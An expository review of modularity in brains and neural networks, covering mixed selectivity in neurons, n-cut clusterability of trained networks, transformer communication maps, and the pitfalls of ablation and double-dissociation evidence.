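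Later studies only partly agree. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice had to combine two cues by an XOR rule to know which way to turn for a reward. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, towards the back of the brain, carried 86% less information about the XOR combination on error trials. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* found no drop in the prefrontal cortex, where the average strength of nonlinear mixing was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on errors. The measures differ, since Rigotti and colleagues assessed a whole population and the later study averaged over single neurons. Comparing correct and error trials also shows only a correlation, since a lapse of attention, for example, could both disturb the mixing and cause the mistake.

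Mixed selectivity can also arise from random connections rather than from learning or evolution. In a model of the prefrontal cortex with 1,000 randomly connected neurons, *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* found mixed selectivity in 99.9% of them. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, showed that fixed random connections only partly explain the mixed selectivity seen in monkeys. They reproduced the pattern by also changing the connections according to a rule inspired by Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. Because a disorganised network would produce mixed neurons anyway, departures from randomness are better evidence of what learning has done.

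### Recordings from across the mouse brain

Most older experiments examined one or two brain areas that the researchers chose because they expected to find something there. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of laboratories in Europe and the United States, instead recorded across the brain while mice performed a single task. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, report data from 279 areas in 139 mice. The electrodes picked up 621,733 sources of activity, and 75,708 of these met strict criteria for being single neurons.

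Mice earned water by turning a wheel to move a visual stimulus from the left or right of a screen to the centre. In each block of trials, the stimulus appeared on one side 80% of the time, so the mice could use their expectations when it was faint. Even when no stimulus appeared, they chose the rewarded side 58.7% of the time.

Activity related to movement and reward appeared almost everywhere, but activity related to the stimulus was much less widespread. When the analysis held the mouse's choice and other variables constant, only 0.5% of neurons responded differently to stimuli on the left and right during the first 100 milliseconds. Even in the visual cortex, the share was no more than about 10%, although many neurons there may respond to parts of the screen where the stimulus never appeared. The signal reached the primary visual cortex after about 42 milliseconds and some midbrain and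 hindbrain areas after 100 to 120 milliseconds.

The same brain can therefore have a fairly local code for one variable and a widespread code for another. But widespread activity does not mean every area is necessary. Meshulam and colleagues note that earlier experimenters sometimes silenced areas associated with decisions without much effect on behaviour.

### Whether mixed neurons fall into classes

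Neurons that respond to a mixture of variables may or may not fall into classes. For example, if half the neurons in an area respond to 2a + b and the other half to a + 2b, where a and b are two variables, every neuron is mixed but there are two classes. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues call such a code categorical in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*. In a category-free code, the mixtures vary without forming groups.

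Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, used the mouse recordings to look for classes of neurons in the cortex. They started with 13,733 neurons from 43 regions and measured how strongly each neuron's activity depended on eight variables, including the stimulus, the choice, the reward and whisker movements. Treating each neuron as a point in a space with eight axes, they used an algorithm to divide the points in each region into clusters. A silhouette score measured how close neurons were to others in their own cluster compared with neurons outside it.

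Clustering algorithms find clusters even in data that has no real groups, so the researchers compared each score with scores from artificial data that had the same average and overall shape but no such groups. Among regions with at least 50 suitable neurons, only three passed: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. Even in these regions, the clusters were not well separated and usually reflected several kinds of variable. In the visual area, for instance, they depended on the stimulus, the choice, the expected side and whisker movements.

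The researchers also ranked the regions from sensory to cognitive according to their anatomical connections. Clustering became weaker along this ranking (a correlation of −0.63) and dimensionality rose (0.75). They measured dimensionality with the participation ratio, which equals d if the variation in activity is spread evenly over d directions and is lower if a few directions dominate. Their mathematical model, which assumes randomly placed clusters, gives its maximum as

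PRmax = Mk(1 + σ²)² / [1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²],

where M is the number of distinguishable conditions, k is the number of clusters and σ is the spread of neurons within each cluster. With 16 conditions and four clusters of identical neurons (σ = 0), the maximum is 64/21, or about 3. If σ = 1, it rises to 256/33, or about 7.8. Identical neurons add nothing new, so four perfect clusters work like four large neurons. The model's predictions matched the measurements well, with a slope of 1.03.

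Posani and colleagues also divided the conditions into two groups in many random ways and counted how often a linear readout could tell the groups apart. Clusters had little effect on this measure. The readout succeeded for about 90% or more of the divisions in almost every region, including those with clusters. High scores were easier to reach because success required an accuracy of only 65%, and the researchers had first merged any conditions that a region's activity did not distinguish. The result still suggests that an area can have classes of neurons and support flexible readouts. According to an article in The Transmitter, dimensionality has several definitions, so the same activity can be high-dimensional by one and low-dimensional by another.

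Other data support a gradual change across the cortex. In *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding*, a study of six visual areas in mice, the share of neurons best predicted by stimulus features fell from 39.6% in the primary visual area to 21.3% in the highest area. The share driven by several sources rose only from 28% to 32.4%, so mixing was already common in the primary visual area. In humans, *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception* found lower dimensionality in early visual areas than in frontal and parietal networks, though only at the level of fMRI voxels.

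### Evidence for specialised classes

Some studies have found classes of neurons well beyond the primary sensory areas. Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) reported them in rats' orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, and a 2021 study by Hocker and colleagues supported the finding. According to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, this work found neurons that respond to confidence and reward when rats make decisions. Liam Paninski, one of Posani's co-authors, told The Transmitter that studies of specialised neurons typically use a single electrode, which can miss quieter neighbours with broader responses.

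A looser statistical standard is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since Posani and colleagues modelled their artificial clouds on a test that Hirokawa's team had used. Differences in tasks and variables are a more plausible explanation. An analysis can only separate neurons along the variables it includes, and confidence was not one of the eight in the mouse study. The mice had also trained extensively on one fairly simple task. Posani and colleagues acknowledge that several complex tasks might reveal more classes, as they do in some artificial recurrent networks. Their evidence against classes is therefore strong for this task but weaker for the cortex in general.

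### Mixed neurons in specialised regions

When Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from different regions, they found clusters across the cortex as a whole and across somatomotor regions that had shown none individually. Prefrontal regions remained mixed even when pooled. A neuron's responses also indicate with surprising accuracy which group of regions it belongs to, according to *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, in which Columbia's Zuckerman Institute announced the study's 2026 publication in *Nature*. Posani compares the pattern to an electoral map, where districts lean clearly one way but neighbours inside each district disagree.

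A region can be specialised even if each neuron in it responds to a mixture of things. If every neuron in one area responds to a different mixture of facial features, and every neuron in another responds to a different mixture of sounds, no neuron can be matched to a single feature or sound, but damage to each area could still impair a different ability. *Heterogeneous Redistribution of Facial Subcategory Information Within and Outside the Face-Selective Domain* found something similar in the macaque temporal cortex. Activity that distinguished faces from other things formed a compact cluster, while information about a face's identity, species or angle of view was spread within and beyond that cluster.

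Mixed selectivity is weak evidence against a region like the fusiform face area being a module if the variables its neurons respond to all belong to face recognition. The evidence is stronger if the same neurons respond to variables from unrelated tasks, but even then only one of those tasks may depend on them, and recordings alone cannot show which tasks do. Mixed selectivity also does not rule out modules defined as subspaces.

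## Clusters in the connections of trained networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, searched for structural modules in the weights of networks that classify images. The paper extends the same group's *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which introduced the method on small perceptrons.

### From weights to a score

The method starts by turning the network into a graph, a set of nodes joined by lines. Each input pixel, unit and output becomes a node. Each weight becomes a line whose strength is the weight's absolute value, so −2 counts as much as +2. The graph leaves out biases. In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels, and the strength of a line is the sum of the absolute values of the weights connecting the two channels.

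The degree of a unit is the total strength of its lines, and the volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its units' degrees. W(X, X̄) is the total strength of the lines that run from group X to the rest of the network. For a division into k groups, the normalized cut is

n-cut = W(X₁, X̄₁)/vol(X₁) + W(X₂, X̄₂)/vol(X₂) + … + W(Xₖ, X̄ₖ)/vol(Xₖ).

Each term in the n-cut is the share of a group's total connection strength, or volume, that leaves the group. A connection inside a group counts twice towards its volume, once for each end. Dividing the n-cut by k, the number of groups, gives the average share.

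Filan and colleagues used 12 clusters. If a network had no structure and the clusters had equal volumes, 11/12 of each cluster's connection strength would lead to other clusters, and the n-cut would be 12 × 11/12 = 11. Their untrained perceptrons had slightly lower n-cuts, between 10.2 and 10.4, presumably because the algorithm looks for a division with a low n-cut, and even with random weights some divisions have lower n-cuts than others.

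No computer can check every possible division of a large network, so the researchers used an approximation called spectral clustering. For two groups, it gives each unit i a number yᵢ, chosen to make this ratio as small as possible:

Σ Aᵢⱼ(yᵢ − yⱼ)² / Σ dᵢyᵢ²

The top sum runs over all connected pairs, Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the line between units i and j, and dᵢ is the degree of unit i. Strongly connected units therefore get similar numbers. The average of the numbers, weighted by degree, must be zero, which rules out giving every unit the same number. The solution is an eigenvector of a matrix called the normalized Laplacian, which a computer can find quickly. To find k groups, the algorithm uses k eigenvectors, which give each unit k coordinates in a k-dimensional space. A standard procedure, k-means, then groups nearby points into k clusters.

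### A network of four units

Suppose units a₁ and a₂ feed units b₁ and b₂. The connections from a₁ to b₁ and from a₂ to b₂ each have a weight of 1, and the other two connections each have a weight of 0.1. Every unit then has a degree of 1.1, and each strongly connected pair has a volume of 2.2. Only the two weak connections, with a total weight of 0.2, run between the pairs, so the n-cut is 0.2/2.2 + 0.2/2.2, or about 0.18. Spectral clustering finds this division by assigning 1 to a₁ and b₁ and −1 to a₂ and b₂.

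If both strong weights belong to a₁ instead, no good division exists. The best available puts a₂ in a group by itself. All of a₂'s connection strength then leaves its group, so a₂ contributes 0.2/0.2 = 1. The other three units contribute 0.2/4.2, for a total of about 1.05. Dividing the network into two pairs would give 1.20.

There are six ways to place two strong weights among four connections. The lowest n-cut is 0.18 in the two arrangements where the strong weights join separate pairs of units, and about 1.05 in the four where they share a unit.

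Filan and colleagues call a low n-cut absolute clusterability. A low n-cut alone does not show that training arranged the weights into groups, because a network with a few strong weights and many weak ones can be easy to divide by chance. They therefore also measured relative clusterability, by randomly shuffling the weights within each layer and clustering the result in the same way. In the four-unit network, 0.18 is below the average of 0.76 over all six arrangements, but a third of all shuffles score equally low, so it is poor evidence that training grouped the weights. Their perceptrons had about 400,000 weights before pruning, so a shuffle is much less likely to match a low score by chance. They made 50 shuffled copies of each network and checked whether the trained one scored lower than all of them.

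### Perceptrons trained on small images

The 2020 experiments used perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 units each. The researchers trained some on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and others on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. After the main training, they pruned each network, removing weak connections in stages until 90% of the weights were zero. They chose pruning because pressure to use fewer connections may have made biological networks modular.

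With four clusters and 320 shuffles per network, 7 of the 10 digit networks and all 10 clothing networks scored lower than every one of their shuffles. The researchers also tried dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training. Dropout made the networks easier to divide, and all 20 networks trained with it scored lower than every one of their shuffles. One might have expected dropout to blur any clusters, since a unit that cannot rely on any single input should spread its connections widely.

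The differences were reliable but small. Digit networks trained with dropout had an average n-cut of 1.84, compared with 2.04 for shuffled versions of the same networks. This means that 46% of a typical cluster's connection strength went to neurons outside the cluster, compared with 51% in the shuffled networks. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes its networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

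The 2021 experiments, with 12 clusters, gave a similar picture. The table shows averages over five digit networks for each kind of training.

| Training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Connection strength leaving a typical cluster | The same in shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning or dropout | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% | 85% |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 83% | 86% |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% | 77% |
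| Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% | 77% |

Each of these 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies, as did the 20 equivalent networks trained on images of clothing. Pruning lowered the n-cut considerably, but almost as much in the shuffled copies. Most of its effect therefore came from having fewer connections, regardless of which ones remained.

Two other results limit the conclusions. When the researchers divided the pruned networks into only two clusters, none of the 40 they tested scored lower than all of its shuffles, so there was no sign of a split into two large parts. They also trained some networks with an L1 penalty, which discourages large weights. After pruning, the digit networks trained this way had an average n-cut of 10.06, compared with 2.72 for their shuffles, which means they were much harder to divide than random arrangements of the same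 weights.

Clusterability seems to come from learning, not from the training algorithm alone. Filan and colleagues tested this by training networks on images of random noise with random labels. Networks given 60,000 images learned nothing, and after pruning they were no easier to divide than their shuffles. When there were only 3,000 images, the networks trained without dropout memorised every label. All ten then scored lower than every shuffle, averaging 8.75 compared with 9.15 for the shuffles, and were about as clusterable as networks that had learned real digits. Clusters can therefore form even when a task has no natural parts.

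### Tasks with separable parts

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters arise when different parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they squeezed two images side by side into one. In the "same" version, both halves belonged to the same class, and the correct answer was that class. In the "different" version, the halves came from random classes, and the correct answer was the last digit of the sum of the two class numbers, so 7 and 8 gave 5. A network could do this by processing each half separately and then combining the results.

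For pruned digit networks, the gap between the trained and shuffled n-cut was 0.11 in the "same" version and 0.72 in the "different" version, as the hypothesis predicts. For clothing, the gaps were 0.35 and 0.41, a much smaller difference. The clothing networks also had a slightly higher n-cut in the "different" version than in the "same" version (8.64 versus 8.45), so in absolute terms they were harder to divide.

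The results were clearer when networks had to calculate 512 polynomials of two inputs, x and y, all built from the same few terms, such as x²y. A network could compute these terms more or less separately and then combine them. After pruning, these networks had an average n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 for shuffled versions of them.

Mixing two kinds of image did not have the same effect. The researchers combined handwritten digits with images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If separate parts of the network had handled the two kinds of image, the mixture should have produced a lower n-cut than either kind alone. Pruned networks without dropout had n-cuts of 8.88 on digits alone, 7.36 on lines alone, and 7.96 or 8.26 on the mixture, depending on how the classes were arranged. Of these tests, this one bears most directly on whether a network develops separate machinery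 for faces and objects, and it showed no sign of a division. But the line images were highly artificial, so the result may not apply to natural images.

### Photographs and larger networks

The 2020 results were weakest for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Only 1 of 10 perceptrons trained without dropout scored lower than all of its shuffles, and 5 of the 10 scored higher than all of them. With dropout, 9 of 10 scored lower. Perceptrons are poorly suited to photographs, and these classified only about 42% of new images correctly.

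In 2021, the researchers tested VGG, a larger convolutional design that classified 86% to 91% of the same photographs correctly. Without pruning, dropout or a penalty on large weights, its average n-cut was 8.19, compared with 3.82 for its shuffles, so the trained networks were again harder to divide than shuffled ones. Only pruning and dropout together reversed this. All five networks trained with both scored lower than every shuffle, averaging 6.34 compared with 7.98 for the shuffles. Dropout is standard practice, but Filan and colleagues point out that pruning is not. Among small convolutional networks trained on digits or clothing, none of the 40 pruned ones scored lower than all their shuffles.

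The group also examined six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Each scored lower than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, without any pruning by the group. The margins were again small:

| ImageNet network | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 |
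| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 |

Inception-V3 seems by far the most modular network because its designers gave it parallel branches. Shuffling the weights leaves those branches in place, and the shuffled copies score almost the same as the trained network. Training added about 1% to its clusterability.

### Whether the clusters have functions

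A cluster of connections does not necessarily have a distinct function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested for such functions by ablation. They divided each network into 16 clusters (32 for ImageNet networks), split each cluster by layer, then silenced one piece at a time and measured the drop in accuracy. For comparison, they silenced 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

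They ranked each piece against its 19 random groups and gave it a number p, from 0.025 if it did the most damage to 0.975 if it did the least. If clusters were no different from random groups, −ln p would average about 0.98 over all the pieces. With clusters based on the weights of the whole network, the average was 2.13 for perceptrons trained on digits, 1.50 for a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 and 2.54 for VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. More clusters were therefore important than would be expected by chance.

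To measure how much a typical cluster mattered, Hod and colleagues also calculated 2x/(x + μ) for each one, where x is the drop in accuracy it caused and μ is the average drop from its random groups. A value of 1 means the cluster mattered as much as a random group. The average was 1.12 for the perceptrons and 1.21 for VGG-16, but only 0.93 for ResNet-18 and 0.68 for the CIFAR-10 network. In the CIFAR-10 network, a few clusters were crucial, but most mattered less than units chosen at random.

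In identifying a functional module, the pattern of errors caused by removing it matters more than their number. For each cluster, Hod and colleagues compared the image class that suffered most from its removal with the class that suffered least. If a cluster served only one class, such as the digit 7, the difference would be large. They found significant evidence of this in almost none of the conditions they tested. On average, removing a cluster spread the damage more evenly across the classes than removing a random group did.

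The clusters may still divide the work in some other way, for example by handling visual features that all the classes share. Hod and colleagues found some support for this by generating images to excite all the units of a cluster at once. In most of the networks, a single image could excite a cluster somewhat more strongly than a random group of units, so units in the same cluster tend to respond to related features. This selectivity does not show that any ability depends on one cluster alone. Grouping units by correlated activity instead of by weights gave broadly similar results.

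### Modules built in from the start

Some training methods encourage clusters. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced one modelled on the brain. Béna and Goodman instead fixed the structural modules in advance to test whether they would develop specialised functions. Their network had two recurrent modules with dense connections inside each and an adjustable number of connections between them. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not.

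This task is almost ideal for specialisation. Each module can recognise its own digit, and the only information it needs from its neighbour is whether the other digit is odd or even. To test whether the modules worked this way, Béna and Goodman froze the trained network and retrained only the last connections of one module to name either digit. They then compared its accuracy on the two digits, using the same difference-over-sum formula as the selectivity index. They also measured specialisation by which weights were most useful for each digit and by how closely a module's activity followed each digit.

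In their earlier experiments, each module had 100 units, with 10,000 possible connections in each direction. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of these connections existed, which corresponds to a Q above 0.49 out of a maximum of 0.5. The measure based on useful weights rose earlier but did not increase much until Q reached about 0.4. A network with a Q of 0.35, which most researchers would consider clearly modular, could have almost no specialisation.

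The later experiments, published in 2025, used smaller modules and replaced the measure based on useful weights with ablation. Specialisation was again only weak at values of Q just above 0.4. When both modules saw both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits alone. They specialised less if the two digits tended to be the same, because knowing one digit then helped to predict the other. With many connections between the modules, specialisation fell sharply as soon as they began to communicate.

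These results make it unlikely that the clusters in ordinary networks are specialised just because they are clusters. When 1% of the possible links between Béna and Goodman's modules exist, about 1% of each module's connections lead outside it. In Filan and colleagues' digit networks, the figure was 70% even after pruning and dropout. The gap is very large, although the comparison is rough. A network with 12 clusters has more connections between clusters than a network with two, and the 1% is not weighted by connection strength.

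Béna and Goodman warn neuroscientists against inferring specialised functions from a brain's wiring alone. But their networks were small, and their task may have made specialisation unusually fragile. The modules needed to exchange only one bit, so even a few connections carried more information than necessary. The threshold might be different if the modules had to exchange more. Béna and Goodman also measured only the two modules they had built, so they could have missed specialised groups of units that spanned both.

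### Transformers

Nobody appears to have published an n-cut for a transformer language model, and there is no comparable measurement of the most capable current systems. The method is hard to apply to transformers because their components exchange information through a shared residual stream.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, came closest by working out which components could communicate through the stream. Each attention head writes in some directions of the stream and reads from others. If a matrix W describes what an earlier component writes and a matrix R what a later one reads, the strength of their link is

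C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the later component reads none of the directions in which the earlier one writes. If the directions were random, C² would average 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream. For the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, d is 768.

This model has 144 attention heads, and an earlier head can influence a later one in three ways, which gives 28,512 possible links. Wang kept the 1,051 links that were much stronger than usual and searched for groups of heads with many links among them. The search produced five groups, each spanning at least 8 of the model's 12 layers. One group of 30 heads included all five known induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it.

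To test this group, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again. An intact model predicts the second copy much better than the first. Replacing the outputs of the 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of this advantage. Doing the same to random sets of heads, with the same number from each layer, typically removed 1.9%. Wang repeated the test on six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and reports similar results.

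This is better evidence of a function than Hod and colleagues found in image networks, because a specific ability depends on a group of heads identified from the weights alone. Part of the effect is unsurprising, since removing just the five induction heads eliminated 60.8% of the advantage, and a random set would usually contain few of them. The other 25 heads account for a substantial part of the loss. Wang chose this group because its function was already known and did not ablate the other four groups, so the experiment does not show a double dissociation.

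Across all pairs of heads, links in the weights poorly predict which heads are active together. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found correlations between the two of −0.03 in the same version of GPT-2 and 0.00 in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. The correlation was higher within some parts of the models, reaching 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia. These results do not necessarily conflict with Wang's, because Li, Han and colleagues, unlike Wang, did not adjust the links for the overall size of each head's weights and included weak links as well as strong ones.

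Li and colleagues left out the MLP layers, and Wang's five groups contain only attention heads. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a larger and more recent model. It found thousands of groups, with apparent roles including grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests for being both necessary and sufficient, within at least one layer, on 10.3% of new prompts.

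## What removing units can and cannot show

Ablation gives better evidence of a function than clustered connections do, but it takes several steps to get from a failed task to a module. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. Removing X harms task A but not task B.
2. Therefore A depends on X.
3. Therefore X is a module for A.

If removing a group of units harms performance on a task, that does not prove that the task depends on those units or that they are specialized for it. The harm may come from whatever the experimenter put in their place, and many untested tasks may depend on the same units. A lack of harm does not prove that the units are unused either, because a network may be able to manage without units it normally uses.

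### Selectivity and need

Researchers often choose units to remove because they are selective. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more. For each unit in several image networks, they calculated a selectivity index comparing its preferred class with all the others, then set the unit to zero and measured the loss on test images. In a perceptron trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the resulting loss was only 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers.

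Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They used a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Each class makes up 1/365 of the test, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points. Removing more selective units tended to cause a larger loss in the worst-affected class.

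The reply supports only a loose link between a unit's selectivity and the network's need for it. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites work in which removing a unit did not always most impair classification of the class that unit responded to most strongly. A unit's activity is also an imperfect guide to its importance. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025), units' activity during a task correlated with their importance for that task at 0.661, but many highly active units had little importance.

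### What to put in a unit's place

The simplest ablation sets a unit's activity to zero, which can change the network's output even when the unit carries no information about the input. Suppose a unit u has an activity of 5 for every input, and the next unit computes ReLU(x + u − 5), which equals x for positive x. Setting u to zero changes the output to ReLU(x − 5), which is wrong for every positive x. Replacing u with its average, 5, leaves the output unchanged.

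Transformers are especially prone to this problem because their components share the residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing an irrelevant component can give later, relevant components inputs outside their usual range. Mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average, is less likely to do so.

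But an average can also be a value that never occurs. The small network described earlier adds two numbers when a cue c is +1 and subtracts them when c is −1. If both kinds of trial are equally common, the average cue is 0. With the cue set to 0 and the inputs 5 and 3, all four hidden units output 0 and the network's output is 0, which is neither the sum nor the difference. Copying the cue from a difference trial into a sum trial with these inputs makes the network output 2, the difference instead of the sum. This error is more informative because it shows that the cue selects the calculation.

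*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two causes of the damage that follows when part of a network is removed. Deletion removes information that the network needs, and only this effect measures what the part contributes. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or create a combination of activities that never arose in training.

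| Ablation | What replaces X's activity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | May be far from any normal value |
| Mean | The average over many inputs | May never occur in normal operation |
| Resampling | The activity from another input chosen at random | Inserts information about that other input |
| Counterfactual | The activity from a matched input that differs in one respect | Needs suitable pairs, and leaves in place whatever the pair shares |
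| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss | Needs a separate search for each part, and may not remove all spoofing |

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a part's activity with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No random replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants. Any damage beyond that minimum must therefore come from spoofing. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 on sentences in which it had to supply the correct one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so nearly nine-tenths of the apparent importance under zeroing came from the replacement value.

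Whether replacing a unit's activity with zero or with its average does more harm depends on the network. Morcos and colleagues found that averages did more harm in their convolutional networks, possibly because ReLU units are often at zero anyway.

Counterfactual ablation suits questions about modules because it can target one kind of information. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task. While the model performed a second task, the experimenters replaced those neurons' activity with the activity they would have had on an alternative version of the second task's input. If this disrupts the second task, the two tasks share resources.

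### Backups, and parts that are necessary or sufficient

Suppose units a and b both have an activity of 1 when a face is present, and an output unit signals "face" if a + b is at least 1. Removing either unit changes nothing, because the other is enough to reach the threshold. An experimenter who removes one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both ends face detection. If the threshold is 2 instead, removing either unit ends face detection, although neither is sufficient for it.

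Trained language models have backups of this kind. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when experimenters ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout, which would be an obvious cause of such redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar compensation for many single attention heads in Pythia-1B, especially in later layers. The compensation was imperfect, so removing a head still had a small but noticeable effect.

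Information can also be spread so widely that no single unit is necessary. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating the unit's output barely changed the model's predictions. The paper attributes this to "redundancy, not irrelevance" and recommends removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer, which removes the feature from every unit that carries it.

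*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) shows how little one can learn by removing single neurons from a small reasoning model. Removing one typically had less effect than a sham change about the size of a rounding error. When Mishra ranked neurons by importance on two halves of the data, the rankings had a correlation of 0.059, compared with 0.781 for groups of 100 neurons. The effects of removing single neurons also did not add up to the effect of removing them together. In all 50 groups tested, the separate effects summed to a slight improvement, but removing the whole group made the model worse in 90% of cases.

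Some units are less redundant than others, however. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that zeroing 2,672 of the 36,864 MLP neurons in Pythia-160M, chosen because they matched neurons in GPT-2, did far more damage than zeroing random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer. Spoofing could explain some of the difference, since the random sets were not matched to the chosen neurons in usual activity.

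To show that part of a model is sufficient for a task, researchers have to ablate everything else. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) use "circuit" to mean a part that is both necessary and sufficient, so the model fails at the task without the circuit but can still do it when only the circuit is left. Circuits are generally no more than 5% of a model.

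Tests of sufficiency can also mislead. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searched for sufficient sets of neurons in simulations based on wiring maps of nervous systems. In one simulation, the search removed all 2,416 neurons it was allowed to remove with little effect on the task. This did not locate a circuit, because the 72 input and output neurons the search always kept reproduced 94.9% of the normal response on their own, and random removal worked about as well. In another simulation, the search did locate neurons that contributed to the task. The 145 input and output neurons alone failed all 32 held-out tests, and adding three neurons from a published circuit restored the task.

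### Transistors that seem to serve one game

Even if a function clearly depends on a unit, that unit may not be a module for the function. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, an early home-computer chip that engineers understand completely. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Removing some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game.

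A transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* and another needed only for *Space Invaders* form a perfect double dissociation, but neither is specialised for running a game. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which the games use in different combinations. Jonas and Kording call the apparent specialisation "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would extend to other games. The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game depended on, but the mistake was to treat a game as a single function.

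Jonas and Kording accept that lesions would have been more meaningful if they could have made the chip repeat one mathematical operation. That is hard to do with an animal but often easy with an artificial network. Still, *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that even when a system has modules, double dissociations typically fail to reveal them.

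### Double dissociations without modules

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) is the best-known challenge to treating double dissociation as evidence of separate modules. It concerns reading after brain damage, where opposite deficits in two patients can suggest that the brain has a separate component for each kind of word. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes one patient, CAV, who could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and another, PW, who could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

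Plaut damaged a network that had learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. Letter units fed 10 hidden units, which fed 98 units for features of meaning. Another 10 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and helped them settle on the right pattern. Concrete words had more features and relied more on the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the direct route from the letters. Cutting connections from the letters therefore mainly impaired abstract words, and cutting clean-up connections mainly impaired concrete ones, even though both kinds of words used both sets.

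Which deficit appeared also depended partly on chance. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) report in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that different random cuts to the same pathway in Plaut's network could produce either deficit. They repeated the experiment in a simpler network with no hidden layer, using 100 damaged copies at each level of damage. Cutting connections between letters and meanings left most copies worse at abstract words but some worse at concrete ones. Cutting connections among the meaning units almost always impaired concrete words more. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, describe such opposite cases in their own single-route network as the tails of a bell curve. A researcher who saw only the two most extreme cases could mistake them for evidence of two modules.

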